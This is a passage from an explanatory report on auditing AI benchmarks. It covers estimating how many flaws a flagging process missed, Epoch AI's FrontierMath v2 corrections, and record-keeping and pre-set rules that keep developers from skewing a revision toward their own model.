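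The interval is wide because each flawed task in the sample stands for 18 tasks in the full set. If the reviewers had found two flawed tasks instead of three, the estimate of missed flaws would drop from 54 to 36 and estimated recall would rise to 63%. A single disputed verdict can therefore shift estimated recall by ten points. Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly. The table assumes that reviewers find flaws in 6% of the sample at every sample size.

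| Unflagged tasks reviewed | Flawed tasks found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 53% | 29% to 84% |
| 100 | 6 | 53% | 35% to 75% |
| 200 | 12 | 53% | 39% to 68% |

Engineers spent two hours per task on SWE-Bench Pro, and at that rate the largest of these samples would take about 400 hours. The smaller sample may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the flags missed many flaws.

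A sample of unflagged tasks can contain no flawed ones even when some were missed. If 3% of the 900 unflagged tasks were flawed, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 22% of the time. Finding no flaws in 50 tasks is still consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8%, or 52 missed flaws, so recall could be as low as 53%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) discusses the same problem in document search, where finding nothing in a small sample of unretrieved documents gives a false impression of perfect recall.

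These intervals account for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes, which matter most when real flaws are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of sound tasks as flawed, a sample of 50 will contain about one false positive, which adds 18 nonexistent flaws to the estimate. It's worth having a second person check every sampled task that the first reviewer calls flawed, and some of those called sound.

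An auditor can also sample some groups more heavily, as long as the estimate accounts for the different sampling rates. Suppose 200 of the 900 unflagged tasks have a 100% pass rate, and the auditor is worried that some of them have weak tests. The auditor reviews 40 of those 200 and finds four flawed tasks, then reviews 35 of the other 700 and finds one. Each flawed task found represents five tasks in the first group and 20 in the second, so the estimate is 4 × 5 + 1 × 20, or 40 missed flaws. Treating the 75 reviewed tasks as one random sample would give 60.

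Comparing the flags with flaws other people found, as Wang and colleagues did for Terminal-Bench 2, takes less work than reviewing a random sample. They did the same for two scientific benchmarks, where their agent found 15 of the 24 flaws Tu and colleagues had listed in one and 10 of the 12 in the other. But this method probably overestimates recall, because both people and the agent are more likely to find obvious flaws.

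### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch AI. It has Tiers 1–3 and a more difficult Tier 4. On 11 May 2026, Epoch reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of these flags were right, but said it would publish corrected scores only after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June and lists the changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

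| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

The revision affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch repaired nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 but removed seven of the 19 faulty ones in Tier 4. Research-level problems may be harder to repair, since few people can work out the right answer.

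The 42% is far above Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on second reviews of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 had errors. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the sample contained 35 problems, of which two had wrong answers and six lacked necessary assumptions. Two in 35 is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 19%. If the six problems are separate from the two and also count as errors, the rate was eight in 35, or 23%, with an interval of about 10% to 40%. So sample size and the definition of an error explain much of the difference. The earlier reviewers probably missed some errors too, and the 2026 count may include smaller ones.

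Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Epoch also calculated version 2 scores for some notable earlier models, so readers can compare new and old models on the same problems. It still links to version 1, which lets outsiders see which version each score belongs to.

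### Records and rules for a revision

So that other people can check a revision, the record for each changed task should show which part changed, why, the evidence for the change and who approved it. Zhai and colleagues mark separately whether the question, the worked solution or the answer changed, and add a short note. Terminal-Bench's maintainers keep a change log for each task and publish their decisions on user-reported issues, including reports they judged mistaken. Publishing the rejected reports lets outsiders challenge those decisions and saves the next auditor from investigating the same complaint.

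Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed the time and memory limits from version 3.0 and removed tasks, so under the numbering rules described earlier, solvers had to run again. But the maintainers can regrade old attempts with a corrected verifier without rerunning the solvers, because version 3.0 started grading by downloading each attempt's files and copying them into a separate container.

The record should also include the same solvers' scores on the old version, the new version and the unchanged tasks alone. If scores on the unchanged tasks move by more than chance would explain, something besides the repairs has changed, such as the scaffold. The largest gain from the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. If its results on the 61 unchanged tasks stayed the same, its pass rate on the 28 repaired tasks must have risen by about 38 points. The solvers' ranking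 changed much less than their scores. Buchanan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions across 19 agents, where 1 means an identical ranking.

The auditor should set the rules for repairing or removing tasks before seeing which model benefits from them. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 tasks, but on 20 borderline tasks, each passes the ten that the other fails. The first model's developer reviews only that model's failures and removes the ten borderline tasks among them. The first model now scores 60 out of 90, or 67%, and the second scores 50, or 56%. Each removal might be defensible on its own, but reviewing only one model's failures has created an 11-point gap between models that had the same score.

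To prevent this, the auditor can write down in advance what counts as a flaw, which tasks reviewers will read, what evidence justifies removing a task and how to settle disagreements. Reviewers may need to read solvers' attempts, but they don't need to know which company's model produced them. These precautions matter most when the auditor has a stake in the scores. Alibaba's Qwen team helped produce HLE-Verified and tested its own model on it. That model gained 8.2 points, within the range of the other models' gains, so there is no sign in the published scores that the revision favoured it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, so Epoch has good reason to keep the old version available and publish other developers' scores on the new one.
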